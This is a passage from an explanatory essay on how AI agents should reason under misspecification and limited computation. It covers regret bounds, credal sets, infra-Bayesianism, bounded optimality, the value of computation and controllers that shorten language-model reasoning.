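where $x_{1:n}$ is what the agent has seen so far and A ranges over all events, including events about the infinite future. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) adds that merging happens only under this condition, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) gives a proof that the condition is essentially necessary.

An agent meets the theorem's condition if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning a positive weight w on the true source. Q(A) is then at least wP(A) for every event A, so any event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. Laplace's agent does not meet the condition even when the coin is biased. Suppose the true bias is 0.7. The agent spreads its prior over infinitely many biases, so a bias of exactly 0.7 has zero weight. Its credence in heads on the next toss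 still converges to 0.7, so an agent can predict the next step well without meeting the condition. But its credence that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.7 stays at zero, although that event is certain.

The theorem also covers only what happens while the agent follows its own policy. AIXI with a dogmatic prior may predict its observations perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if it did anything else. An agent also can't use the theorem to check whether its prior meets the condition. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) describes its Bayesian interpretation as one forecaster's belief that two sets of forecasts will converge, and that belief could be wrong.

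Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that some guarantees still hold under misspecification if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means it settles into a stable long-run distribution. Kosoy considers this assumption too strong, because the physical world settles completely only at thermodynamic equilibrium, when nothing interesting happens.

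### Competing with the best expert

An agent can also give up on finding the truth and aim to do almost as well as the best of a fixed set of advisers. Computer scientists call these advisers experts, though they may be simple rules or bad forecasters. The agent's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the expert that turns out to be best.

The standard method is the exponential-weights algorithm, which *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) traces to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth in 1989 and to later work by Vladimir Vovk and others. Each of N experts starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the agent picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its advice. It then sees the loss of every expert, a number from 0 to 1, and multiplies each expert's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\text{loss}}$. The higher the learning rate η, the faster an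 expert that does badly loses weight.

The proof follows the total weight of all the experts. After T rounds, this total is at least the weight of the best expert, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is that expert's total loss. On the other hand, the total shrinks in every round in which the agent expects to lose something. By a standard inequality, its logarithm falls by at least η times the agent's expected loss, minus η²/8. Putting the two facts together gives

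$$\text{regret} \leq \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The best choice of η is $\sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the theorem in this form, from Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's textbook. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the agent's total expected loss is at most about 152 above that of the best expert, or 0.015 a round. The proof does not depend on where the losses come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them.

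The algorithm is closely related to conditionalisation. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) treats the starting weights as a prior and the updated weights as a posterior. If an expert's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and η is 1, then the multiplier is that probability, so the update is Bayes' rule. For this loss, the Bayesian mixture's total loss is never more than ln N above that of the best hypothesis, whether or not any hypothesis is true.

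For example, suppose an agent faces the coin with doubling runs and has two experts, Laplace's rule and the rule that expects a repeat. The bound on its regret over 16,383 tosses is about 75, so it expects fewer than 90 mistakes in total instead of 5,500. Each mistake costs an expert less than 2% of its weight. A Bayesian who modelled the second rule as infallible would have discarded it for good at the second toss. (A more careful Bayesian would give the rule a small chance of error and do well too.)

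This guarantee is only as good as the best expert. It also becomes much weaker in bandit problems, where the agent sees only the result of its own choice, like a gambler playing one slot machine at a time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that regret in these problems grows with the square root of the number of policies instead of its logarithm. With a million policies and 10,000 rounds, the square-root bound is about 100,000, more than the agent could possibly lose. If the agent could see every policy's loss, the bound would be 263.

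Regret can also be misleading when actions have lasting effects. Suppose a business partner cooperates until the agent first cheats, and then never again. After that, the expert that recommends honesty looks bad, because the agent has only recorded how honesty does against a hostile partner. The agent can have low regret and still have ruined a profitable relationship. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of multi-step problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight has to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

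### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Another approach is to let a hypothesis leave some questions open. Decision theorists studied such beliefs long before anyone applied them to learning machines. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, and a bet on a colour pays 90 if the ball is that colour.

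| Bet | Expected payoff if no balls are black | Expected payoff if 60 are black | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Black | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. No single credence in black explains both choices, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. As in the Allais choices, the preference reverses when a consequence shared by both options changes, in this case what happens if the ball is yellow.

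Both preferences make sense for someone who looks at the last column. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. They kept independence only for cases where the agent mixes both options with the same certain outcome. They also required an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a coin toss between them at least as much as either. In the urn, black and yellow each have a worst case of 0, but tossing a coin to decide which to bet on has an expected payoff of 30 whatever the mix. An agent that satisfies their axioms acts as if it had a set C of priors and valued each option f by its worst expected utility:

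$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

The rule is called maxmin expected utility because the agent maximises this minimum. Isaac Levi called a closed, convex set of distributions a credal set, and Peter Walley built a general theory of probability on such sets in 1991. Under maxmin, the robot at the unsurveyed bridge prefers to wait because the worst-case value of crossing is −12, whereas under Bewley's theory it waited only because waiting was the status quo.

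An agent whose set of priors is too wide learns nothing from evidence. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that an agent whose credence covers the whole range from 0 to 1 cannot learn from experience in certain cases. Suppose the set for a coin includes every prior over its bias, even those that barely change with evidence. After 100 heads in 100 tosses, some prior in the set still gives heads a probability near zero, so the range has hardly changed.

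### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a theory designed to learn from experience while leaving some questions open. They called it infra-Bayesianism and began to publish it in 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In its simplest version, each hypothesis is a credal set and the agent has an ordinary prior over these sets. It values a policy π by taking the worst case within each hypothesis and then averaging over hypotheses:

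$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{P \in C_i} \mathbb{E}_P[U \mid \pi]$$

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of an endless string of bits and the hypothesis that every second bit is 0. The credal set for this hypothesis contains all the distributions in which those bits are 0, including distributions that no computer could simulate. An ordinary Bayesian could put a prior over the set, but that would average it into a single distribution with definite predictions for the other bits. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn that every second bit is 0 without committing to a distribution over the others. It still needs the truth to lie in one of its sets, but this is a much weaker requirement than having a complete description of the world.

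Updating is harder for sets than for single distributions. Conditionalising every distribution in the set, which is the obvious method, can make an agent abandon its own plan. Suppose an agent wins 90 if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow, and otherwise can bet on red or black for the same prize. Planning ahead, it prefers to bet on black, because black or yellow is worth 60 in the worst case and red or yellow is worth only 30. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditionalises each distribution, betting on red is worth at least 30 and betting on black may be worth nothing, so it switches to red.

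The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by keeping a record of what the agent would have received in the cases it has now ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b), a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. When the agent observes L, the pair becomes

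$$\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

where g is the agent's return. The first part keeps only the cases consistent with L, and the offset gains the expected return from the others. A rescaling of the whole set follows. In the urn, the distribution with 60 yellow balls gets an offset of 60, and the one with 60 black balls gets 0. Before rescaling, the worst case is again 60 for black and 30 for red, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is the same for every option and the rule reduces to conditionalisation.

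### Omega's two questions

Gelb uses a bet to argue that an agent needs sets of this type. A powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of the answer being yes. Omega asks one of them. Bob, a Bayesian, may answer or decline, and gains 1.10 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. Bob treats the choice of question as irrelevant, so he expects to gain 0.05 and accepts. But Omega knows the answers and can predict what Bob would say to each question. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, Omega can ask him one that he will get wrong, so his real expectation is

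$$0.25 \times 1.10 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475$$

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, believes each answer is equally likely to be yes or no but leaves open how Omega chooses between the questions. For any pair of answers she might give, her credal set includes a distribution under which her expected loss is also 0.475. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution, so she declines.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book against Bob, but a Dutch book guarantees a loss, and Bob wins a quarter of the time. He is nearly certain to lose overall only if the bet is repeated; after 100 rounds, his chance of being ahead is below one in 100,000. Omega also needs to know the answers, whereas de Finetti's bookmaker needs only the agent's prices. Bob's credences can be coherent. His mistake is about how Omega picks the questions, so the case is closer to buying a used car from someone who knows which cars are bad.

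A Bayesian with a richer prior can avoid the loss. Suppose Bob gives credence q to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions he will get wrong, and otherwise thinks the choice is innocent. He expects to gain 0.05 − 0.525q, so he should decline if q is above about 9.5%. Each loss multiplies the odds of the hostile hypothesis by 1.5, and each win halves them. If he starts at 1% and Omega is hostile, he stops after about twenty rounds on average, having lost around 9. Bob only has to believe that the choice of question may depend on his policy, not that his answers change the facts.

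That prior protects Bob only from the kinds of Omega it includes. An Omega that played fair for a while, then cheated for longer, would require another hypothesis, just as the coin with doubling runs did. Ingrid does not need to guess the pattern, but she may also be too cautious. If she can choose her answers by tossing a coin that Omega cannot predict, she will be right half the time whichever question Omega asks, and can expect to gain 0.05 a round. Declining is her best choice only if Omega can predict the coin or the rules forbid using one.

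### Guarantees for repeated choice

To show that such an agent learns, infra-Bayesians need a measure of regret that does not require it to know an adversary's moves. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced one for bandits. Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every option x, and nature may choose any distribution in the true hypothesis's set, with a new choice in each round. The agent's regret over T rounds is

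$$R_T = T\,\max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

where h* is the true hypothesis and r the reward. The comparison is with an agent that knows the true credal sets but not what nature will choose from them. Appel and Kosoy illustrate the idea with a household robot. The robot may be able to learn exact probabilities for how cups and brooms move, but it can describe the people in the house only with sets of probabilities.

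Their 2025 paper gives an algorithm in two parts. The first part estimates how the world behaves by running an imaginary betting market, where each hypothesis is a trader. The algorithm sets the odds so that the traders' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The trader for a true hypothesis profits whenever the odds fall outside that hypothesis's credal set, but it can never own more than the total wealth, so the total error is limited. With 100 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the sum of the squared errors is at most about 9.9, however many rounds there are. A separate pessimistic trader profits when the market overestimates rewards. The second part picks actions that either have low regret or help tell the hypotheses apart.

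For problems with several steps and a finite number of states, the regret bound now grows in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes T, while the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, leaving out constants, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The set-based approach also covers pure prediction. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies hypotheses that each allow several answers and proves that the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is always either constant, about √N, or about N, apart from logarithmic factors.

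Appel and Kosoy did not try to make their algorithm fast. Kosoy and Pathak found a case where an agent can learn in polynomial time with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. The options and the outcomes must each form a ball (the inside of a sphere in any number of dimensions), and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the option to the average outcome. Their algorithm starts with a small set of average outcomes it treats as possible, plays the option with the best worst case within that set, and enlarges the set when the results fall too far outside it. Regret stays low because the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of about $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to about $\sqrt{T}$.

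Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known and most computer scientists think none exists. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes. In one construction, learning is hard even though an agent that knew the true hypothesis could easily choose the best option.

### The trapped arm

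Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems with no lasting states and a finite number of outcomes. As a check, they gave it a single distribution, and it behaved identically to a Bayesian agent.

Their first test of uncertainty used two slot machines. Machine 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and machine 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, but the probabilities can change in any way every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always played machine 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if machine 1 had paid better for a long time, because machine 1's probability could drop to 0.3 in the next round. Its worst case was better than that of a Bayesian agent that was certain of one unlucky combination of extreme probabilities. But this is a weak comparison, since a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior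 over the ranges would also have played machine 2.

The trap experiment is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000, while in safe worlds it does not. The infra-Bayesian agent used an ordinary prior for which arm was better, but assigned no single probability to the world being safe. All the agents in the table chose the arm that looked best at each step.

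| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A Bayesian with a badly wrong prior did terribly, and adding random exploration (Thompson sampling) barely helped. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it nearly the largest possible regret. The reported figures are consistent with 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, so the largest possible regret in a safe world would be 100 rounds × 0.4 per round = 40.

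The same figures suggest that the Bayesian's failure depended on a rather extreme prior. Pulling the trapped arm loses about 10 on average, while the better arm's reward is only 0.4 higher than the other's. A Bayesian that knew which arm had the higher reward would therefore avoid that arm if its credence in a risky world were above about 4%. The experiment tested no Bayesian with a prior between 1% and 99%. It shows that leaving a question open can protect an agent from a disastrous guess, but a Bayesian with a moderate credence in a risky world would probably have been safe too.

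### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2026 that an agent would be far worse off if it treated everything it cannot model as an adversary. A young child cannot check most of what its parents tell it, but would do badly if it prepared for the worst whenever they spoke. Ngo would rather an agent decide how much to trust each part of the world it cannot model.

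Infra-Bayesians reply that an agent becomes less suspicious as it learns. It tries its more optimistic hypotheses first, which gradually shrinks the region it treats as adversarial. If some simple policy reliably did well in that region, the agent could learn the hypothesis that this policy gets at least a certain reward. They argue that anything the agent can never learn to exploit might as well be hostile. On this view, the child would soon learn that it does better by listening to its parents.

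Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm does work this way, since it starts out optimistic and becomes more cautious only when the results require it. The agent in the trap experiment instead put the safe and risky worlds in the same credal set, so it judged every arm by the risky case. This made it too cautious to pull the good arm the many times needed to learn that it was safe. Trying the optimistic hypothesis first would have solved this problem in a safe world, but would have led the agent straight into the trap in a risky one. The infra-Bayesian reply is therefore convincing where the agent can recover from its mistakes and has many rounds to learn from them, but much less convincing where one mistake can be ruinous.

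An agent can also keep the sets of distributions without the worst-case rule. Wyeth and Hutter interpret the missing probability in Solomonoff's predictor as ignorance, which gives a credal set containing every way of dividing that probability among the possible continuations. They point out that the agent still needs a decision rule. If it assumes the worst case and rewards are never negative, it acts just as the original AIXI does. A more permissive rule allows any option that no single rival beats under every distribution in the set. In Ellsberg's urn, this rule would let the agent bet on either red or black. In the trap experiment, it would let an agent that knew which arm gave more reward pull either one.

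## How should an agent act when thinking itself has a cost?

An agent that keeps a set of distributions has more to calculate than one with a single prior, and even a single prior can be too much. A full distribution over thirty yes-or-no facts needs more than a billion probabilities. A Bayesian network reduces the storage by combining a diagram with a table for each fact. Arrows in the diagram run from each fact to the facts that depend on it directly. A fact's table gives its probability for every combination of values of its parents, the facts with arrows into it. If no fact has more than two parents, thirty facts need at most 120 numbers.

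Calculating with those numbers is still hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that working out an exact probability in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because networks can encode logic puzzles. One such puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of letters satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x or y or not z". In the corresponding network, each letter is a fair coin flip, each condition is true or false depending on its letters, and a final fact is true only when every condition holds. A chain of intermediate facts keeps the probability tables small. The probability of the final fact is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An agent that could always calculate this probability quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which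 computer scientists have failed to do for half a century.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteed approximation is NP-hard too. Suppose an agent could always estimate a probability to within 0.4, and it estimates the probability that x is true given that every condition holds. If the puzzle has a solution, the estimate tells the agent how to set x. If the estimate is above 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so there is a solution in which x is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or lower, the real probability is below 1, so there is a solution in which x is false. The agent can fix x accordingly and go on to y. After one estimate per letter, it has found a solution if there is one. The same argument works for any guaranteed error below 0.5, but not for 0.5 itself, which an agent can guarantee by always answering 0.5.

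Neither theorem shows that inference is hard in the particular network an agent uses. Exact calculation is fast if the network has low treewidth, which roughly means that its shape is close to a tree. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) shows, under some assumptions from complexity theory and graph theory, that no other restriction on shape is enough. Restricting the probabilities also helps. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a fast randomised approximation for networks without extreme probabilities. Whether it is fast depends on how much a fact's probability can vary with its parents. The bridge alarm is 18 times as likely to sound on a faulty bridge as on a sound one, which is a small enough ratio. In the logic puzzle the ratio is infinite, because the coins settle each condition with certainty. Huggins concludes that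 determinism makes inference hard, which is a problem for an agent that has to reason about machinery or arithmetic.

An agent may also not need the exact probability. The robot at the bridge only has to know whether the chance of a fault is above one in eleven, and a rough estimate is often enough for that. But the theorems do not specify how rough an estimate the robot should accept, or when it should stop calculating and act.

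### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon raised this question in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his aim of replacing the perfectly rational agent of economics with one whose choices fit the information and computing power that real organisms have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which the agent sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches that level.

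For example, suppose a robot can inspect possible crossings at a cost of 0.2 each, and each crossing is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. The best aspiration level is then 8. Once the robot has found a crossing worth 8, the next inspection has a one-in-five chance of finding a better one, and the improvement would average 1, so the expected gain equals the cost of inspecting. With this level, the robot inspects five crossings on average, at a total cost of 1, and accepts one worth 9 on average, so it nets 8. If it held out for 9.9 instead, it would inspect a hundred crossings on average and net about −10.

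Calculating the best aspiration level requires knowing how good the options that meet it tend to be, and someone has to do that calculation. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, say that satisficing describes real behaviour well but never became a general theory of what agents should do. Theorists could find the best aspiration level for some problems, but they took the rest of the agent's design as fixed.

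### The value of a computation

In 1967 Savage described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. His theory required the person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He suspected that no theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox, but could not prove it. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good allowed for this cost by distinguishing ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

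Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a method around 1990. They treated each computation as an action with its own expected value. If a computation *c* will return some result *r*, its value is

$$VOC(c) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\max_a EU(a \mid r)\big] - \max_a EU(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is what the agent expects to get if it thinks and then chooses, and the second is what it expects if it chooses now.

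Suppose option A is worth 10 for certain, and option B is worth either 0 or 16 with equal chance. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that acts at once takes A and gets 10. If it first works out what B is worth, it will take B if the value is 16 and A if it is 0, for an expected result of 13. Working this out is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than 3.

The computation is valuable only because it might change the choice. If B were worth either 0 or 8, the agent would take A whatever it found, so any thinking would be wasted. A less reliable computation is worth less. A check that is right 75% of the time would raise the expected result from 10 to 11, but one that is right 60% of the time would not raise it, because B would be worth only 9.6 on average after a favourable check and the agent would still take A.

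An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore never run a 60% check. But if two independent checks both favour B, B's expected value rises to about 11.1, enough to change the choice. This happens 26% of the time, so the pair is worth 0.28 before costs. The agent can stop if the first check doesn't favour B, so it needs 1.5 checks on average, and the plan is worthwhile if each costs less than about 0.19. Newer models handle such cases by treating deliberation as a sequence of decisions. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes this approach, in which the value of a computation includes the value of the later computations it makes possible.

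The formula also has a weak foundation. The value of B might be a fact of arithmetic, like Savage's digit of π, and an agent with coherent credences would already know it. Russell and Wefald treated the results of computations as if they were random, and admitted that without suitable axioms their results had "only a heuristic basis". Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote the admission and report that nobody had yet found satisfactory axioms for reasoning with limited computation. (Theories of logical uncertainty try to supply probabilities for unproved statements.)

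### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. It took a few lines of arithmetic for A and B, but a chess program that did the same for every position it might examine could run out of time before examining any. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) states the problem formally. The agent maximises U(π) − C(π), where U(π) is the utility of a policy π and C(π) is the cost of evaluating it. But maximising this difference has its own cost, C′(π), which the agent should subtract as well, and so on without end. Each new problem also tends to be harder than the one before.

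An agent can stop the regress with a rule of thumb, as chess programs successfully do when they limit how many moves ahead they search. But Good's theory doesn't justify such a rule, because for any single move, some other sequence of computations would have been better, and a type II rational agent is supposed to find it.

### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian proposed to judge the agent's program as a whole. Let M be the agent's hardware, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs that M can run, and p(E) the probability that the agent will find itself in environment E. The bounded-optimal program is

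$$l_{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_E p(E)\,V(l, M, E)$$

where V is the utility of what happens when M runs program *l* in E. Time that the program spends on thinking, or on thinking about thinking, counts against it only through its effects, such as a missed deadline. The program does not have to justify how long it thinks, so the regress never starts. Some program on the list must also be the best, since a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, Russell and Subramanian put the number at 2 to the power of about 67 million.

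Once the burden of calculation is counted, the robot with a wire from the alarm to the brakes can be better than one that calculates. Suppose the designer thinks the share of faulty bridges is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and that a calculating robot would know which. At 1% the two robots do equally well, but at 0.5% the calculating robot averages 9.45 per bridge and the wired robot 9.40. Calculation therefore gains only about 0.025 per bridge on average, and if its burden is greater than that, the wire is the better program.

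Russell and Subramanian proved which programs are best for a simple type of agent. The agent has several decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality, and acts on the best answer it has when time runs out. If the deadline is known, the agent should run only the best procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, it can do better by running several in order. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and gives an answer of quality 0.5, a slow one takes 5 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.9, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Either procedure alone gives an average quality of 0.45, while running the quick one and then the slow one gives 0.61.

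They tested this in a simulation of a machine that reads postcodes and has to sort each letter before the next arrives. The program could use 40 neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grew when arrival times varied more.

Faster hardware can make up for not knowing the deadline. A universal program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. By the time it finishes the one suited to the real deadline, it has used less than four times the time available, so on a machine four times as fast it does at least as well as a program designed for that deadline. If there is no deadline but an answer loses value the longer it takes, somebody has to set how good an answer must be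 for the program to stop. This threshold is Simon's aspiration level.

Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Perfect reasoners who play a fixed number of rounds betray each other in every one. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that if the players are machines with limited memory, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

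Bounded optimality gives the designer two difficult tasks. The first is to know p(E), the distribution of environments. If the designer overlooked a region where 60% of bridges are faulty, the wired robot would lose about 2.2 per bridge there, while a calculating robot that knew the percentage would wait. The second is to find the best program, and searching 2^67,000,000 programs is infeasible. Russell and Subramanian succeeded because they considered only sequences of ready-made procedures. They expected the strict standard to be hard to meet for richer designs, and suggested accepting programs that would match the best one if they ran on a machine faster by some constant factor.

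Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, object that bounded optimality still computes the agent separately from its environment, so nothing in the environment can damage its memory or rewrite its code. (Theories of boundedly rational inductive agents take up the case of an agent that is part of the world it predicts.)

### Explaining behaviour by its costs

Psychologists use the same idea to study how people think. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, the researcher describes the problem a mind faces, the mental operations available to it, and the time and effort they take. The researcher then works out the best way to use those operations and compares it with what people do.

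Suppose one of two lights comes on in each round, the left one 70% of the time, and a person earns 1 for each correct guess. Always guessing left would be right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess left in about 70% of rounds, which makes them right only 58% of the time. This can still be the best available method if the person has kept no tally and can only recall past rounds at random, at a cost of 0.02 each. Recalling one round and guessing the same light is right 58% of the time and nets an average of 0.56. Recalling three and going with the majority is right about 61% of the time, but nets slightly less.

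This explanation depends on the cost of recall. If recalling a round cost 0.01, recalling three rounds would be better than recalling one. Researchers therefore need independent evidence about mental costs. Otherwise they could make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing a suitable cost, much as they could by choosing a suitable utility function.

### A charge for leaving the default

The information-theoretic model puts the cost of thinking in a single formula. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derived it from axioms. The agent starts with a default policy Q, which gives the probability that it would choose each option without thinking. Deliberation changes this to a new policy P. The agent's objective is its expected utility minus a charge for moving away from the default:

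$$F[P] = \sum_x P(x)\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if P equals Q. The number α sets how heavily thinking is penalized, and a higher α means a smaller penalty.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot help. Adding probability to option *x* changes F at the rate $U(x) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} + 1\right)$, so this rate must be the same for every option. For some constant *k*, then,

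$$U(x) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = k, \quad\text{so}\quad P(x) = Q(x)\,e^{\alpha(U(x)-k)}$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes *k* and gives the exponential choice rule:

$$P(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{\sum_{y} Q(y)\,e^{\alpha U(y)}}$$

F is concave for positive α, so this policy maximizes it. The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior and $e^{\alpha U(x)}$ as the likelihood.

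In the choice between A and B, the expected utilities are 10 and 8, and the default picks each option half the time. If α is 0.5, the rule picks A with probability 73%, which gives an expected utility of 9.46, a charge of 0.22 and a net value of 9.24. Always picking A would raise the expected utility to 10 but the charge to 1.39, for a net value of 8.61. At α = 0 the agent keeps to the default, at α = 2 it picks A 98% of the time, and as α grows without limit it becomes an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

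Ortega and colleagues also give a simple way to carry out the rule, which amounts to satisficing with a random threshold. The agent draws an option at random from Q and accepts it with probability $e^{\alpha(U(x)-U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example, it always accepts A and accepts B 37% of the time, so it needs about one and a half draws on average. The number of draws depends on how common good options are under the default, not on how many options there are, so an agent can choose from a million policies after looking at only a few if good ones are common.

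The same search explains why the cost is logarithmic. If a random draw hits the target with probability *p*, the search takes 1/*p* draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require the costs of a search's successive stages to sum to its total cost, and only a logarithm of *p* satisfies this. The cost is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the average number of draws. A search that needs a million draws costs only twice as much as one that needs a thousand, though on most computers it takes a thousand times as long. The model also assumes that a single number α can summarise every limit on the agent's time, memory and energy, and that the agent can easily evaluate any one option.

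In this model, the agent does not need to know the cost of its own thinking. It tries to maximise utility until its resources run out, at a moment it could not foresee, and then acts on what it has. An outside observer can describe the result as a trade-off between utility and cost. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) calls this the fundamental difference from Russell's approach, where the agent reasons about its own costs. The model avoids the regress of reasoning about the cost of reasoning, but it provides no rule the agent could use to decide when to stop.

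### How long should a language model reason?

Developers of language models now face this question in practice. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and every token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time. Longer reasoning often helps, but only up to a point. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that models perform best at a "critical length" of reasoning. *Think or Not?* (2025) finds that longer reasoning brings diminishing returns across several models and benchmarks, and sometimes lowers accuracy.

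In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) treat overthinking as a failure to weigh the benefit of more computation against the resources it uses. They trained a small language model, the controller, to supervise a larger one without changing the larger model. At the ends of paragraphs, the controller reads the reasoning so far and either lets it continue or directs the larger model to be more concise, skip ahead or conclude. During training, the controller received a reward for each correct answer and a bonus if the reasoning was shorter than in other correct attempts at the same problem. Wrong answers got the same penalty whatever their length, so the controller had no incentive to give up early.

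The results below are averages over three mathematics tests and one science test. Wen and colleagues trained the controller on the 7-billion-parameter model and then applied it unchanged to the larger one.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Little or no reasoning | 47.2% | −65% |
| 7 billion parameters | Ordinary reasoning | 53.3% | none |
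| 7 billion parameters | With controller | 59.0% | −47% |
| 32 billion parameters | Little or no reasoning | 57.3% | −66% |
| 32 billion parameters | Ordinary reasoning | 62.3% | none |
| 32 billion parameters | With controller | 62.1% | −46% |

The savings in length are large for both models, but only the smaller one became more accurate. Some of the differences also come from very few questions. For example, the AIME mathematics competition has 30 problems, so the smaller model's improvement from 50.0% to 56.7% is two more correct answers.

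This method is closer to bounded optimality than to type II rationality. Training searches for a controller that does well on average over a collection of problems, rather than calculating the value of each further paragraph, and the result depends on that collection. The regress partly remains, because the reward counts only the tokens that the supervised model writes. It leaves out the computation of the controller, which has 4 billion parameters and rereads the reasoning repeatedly.

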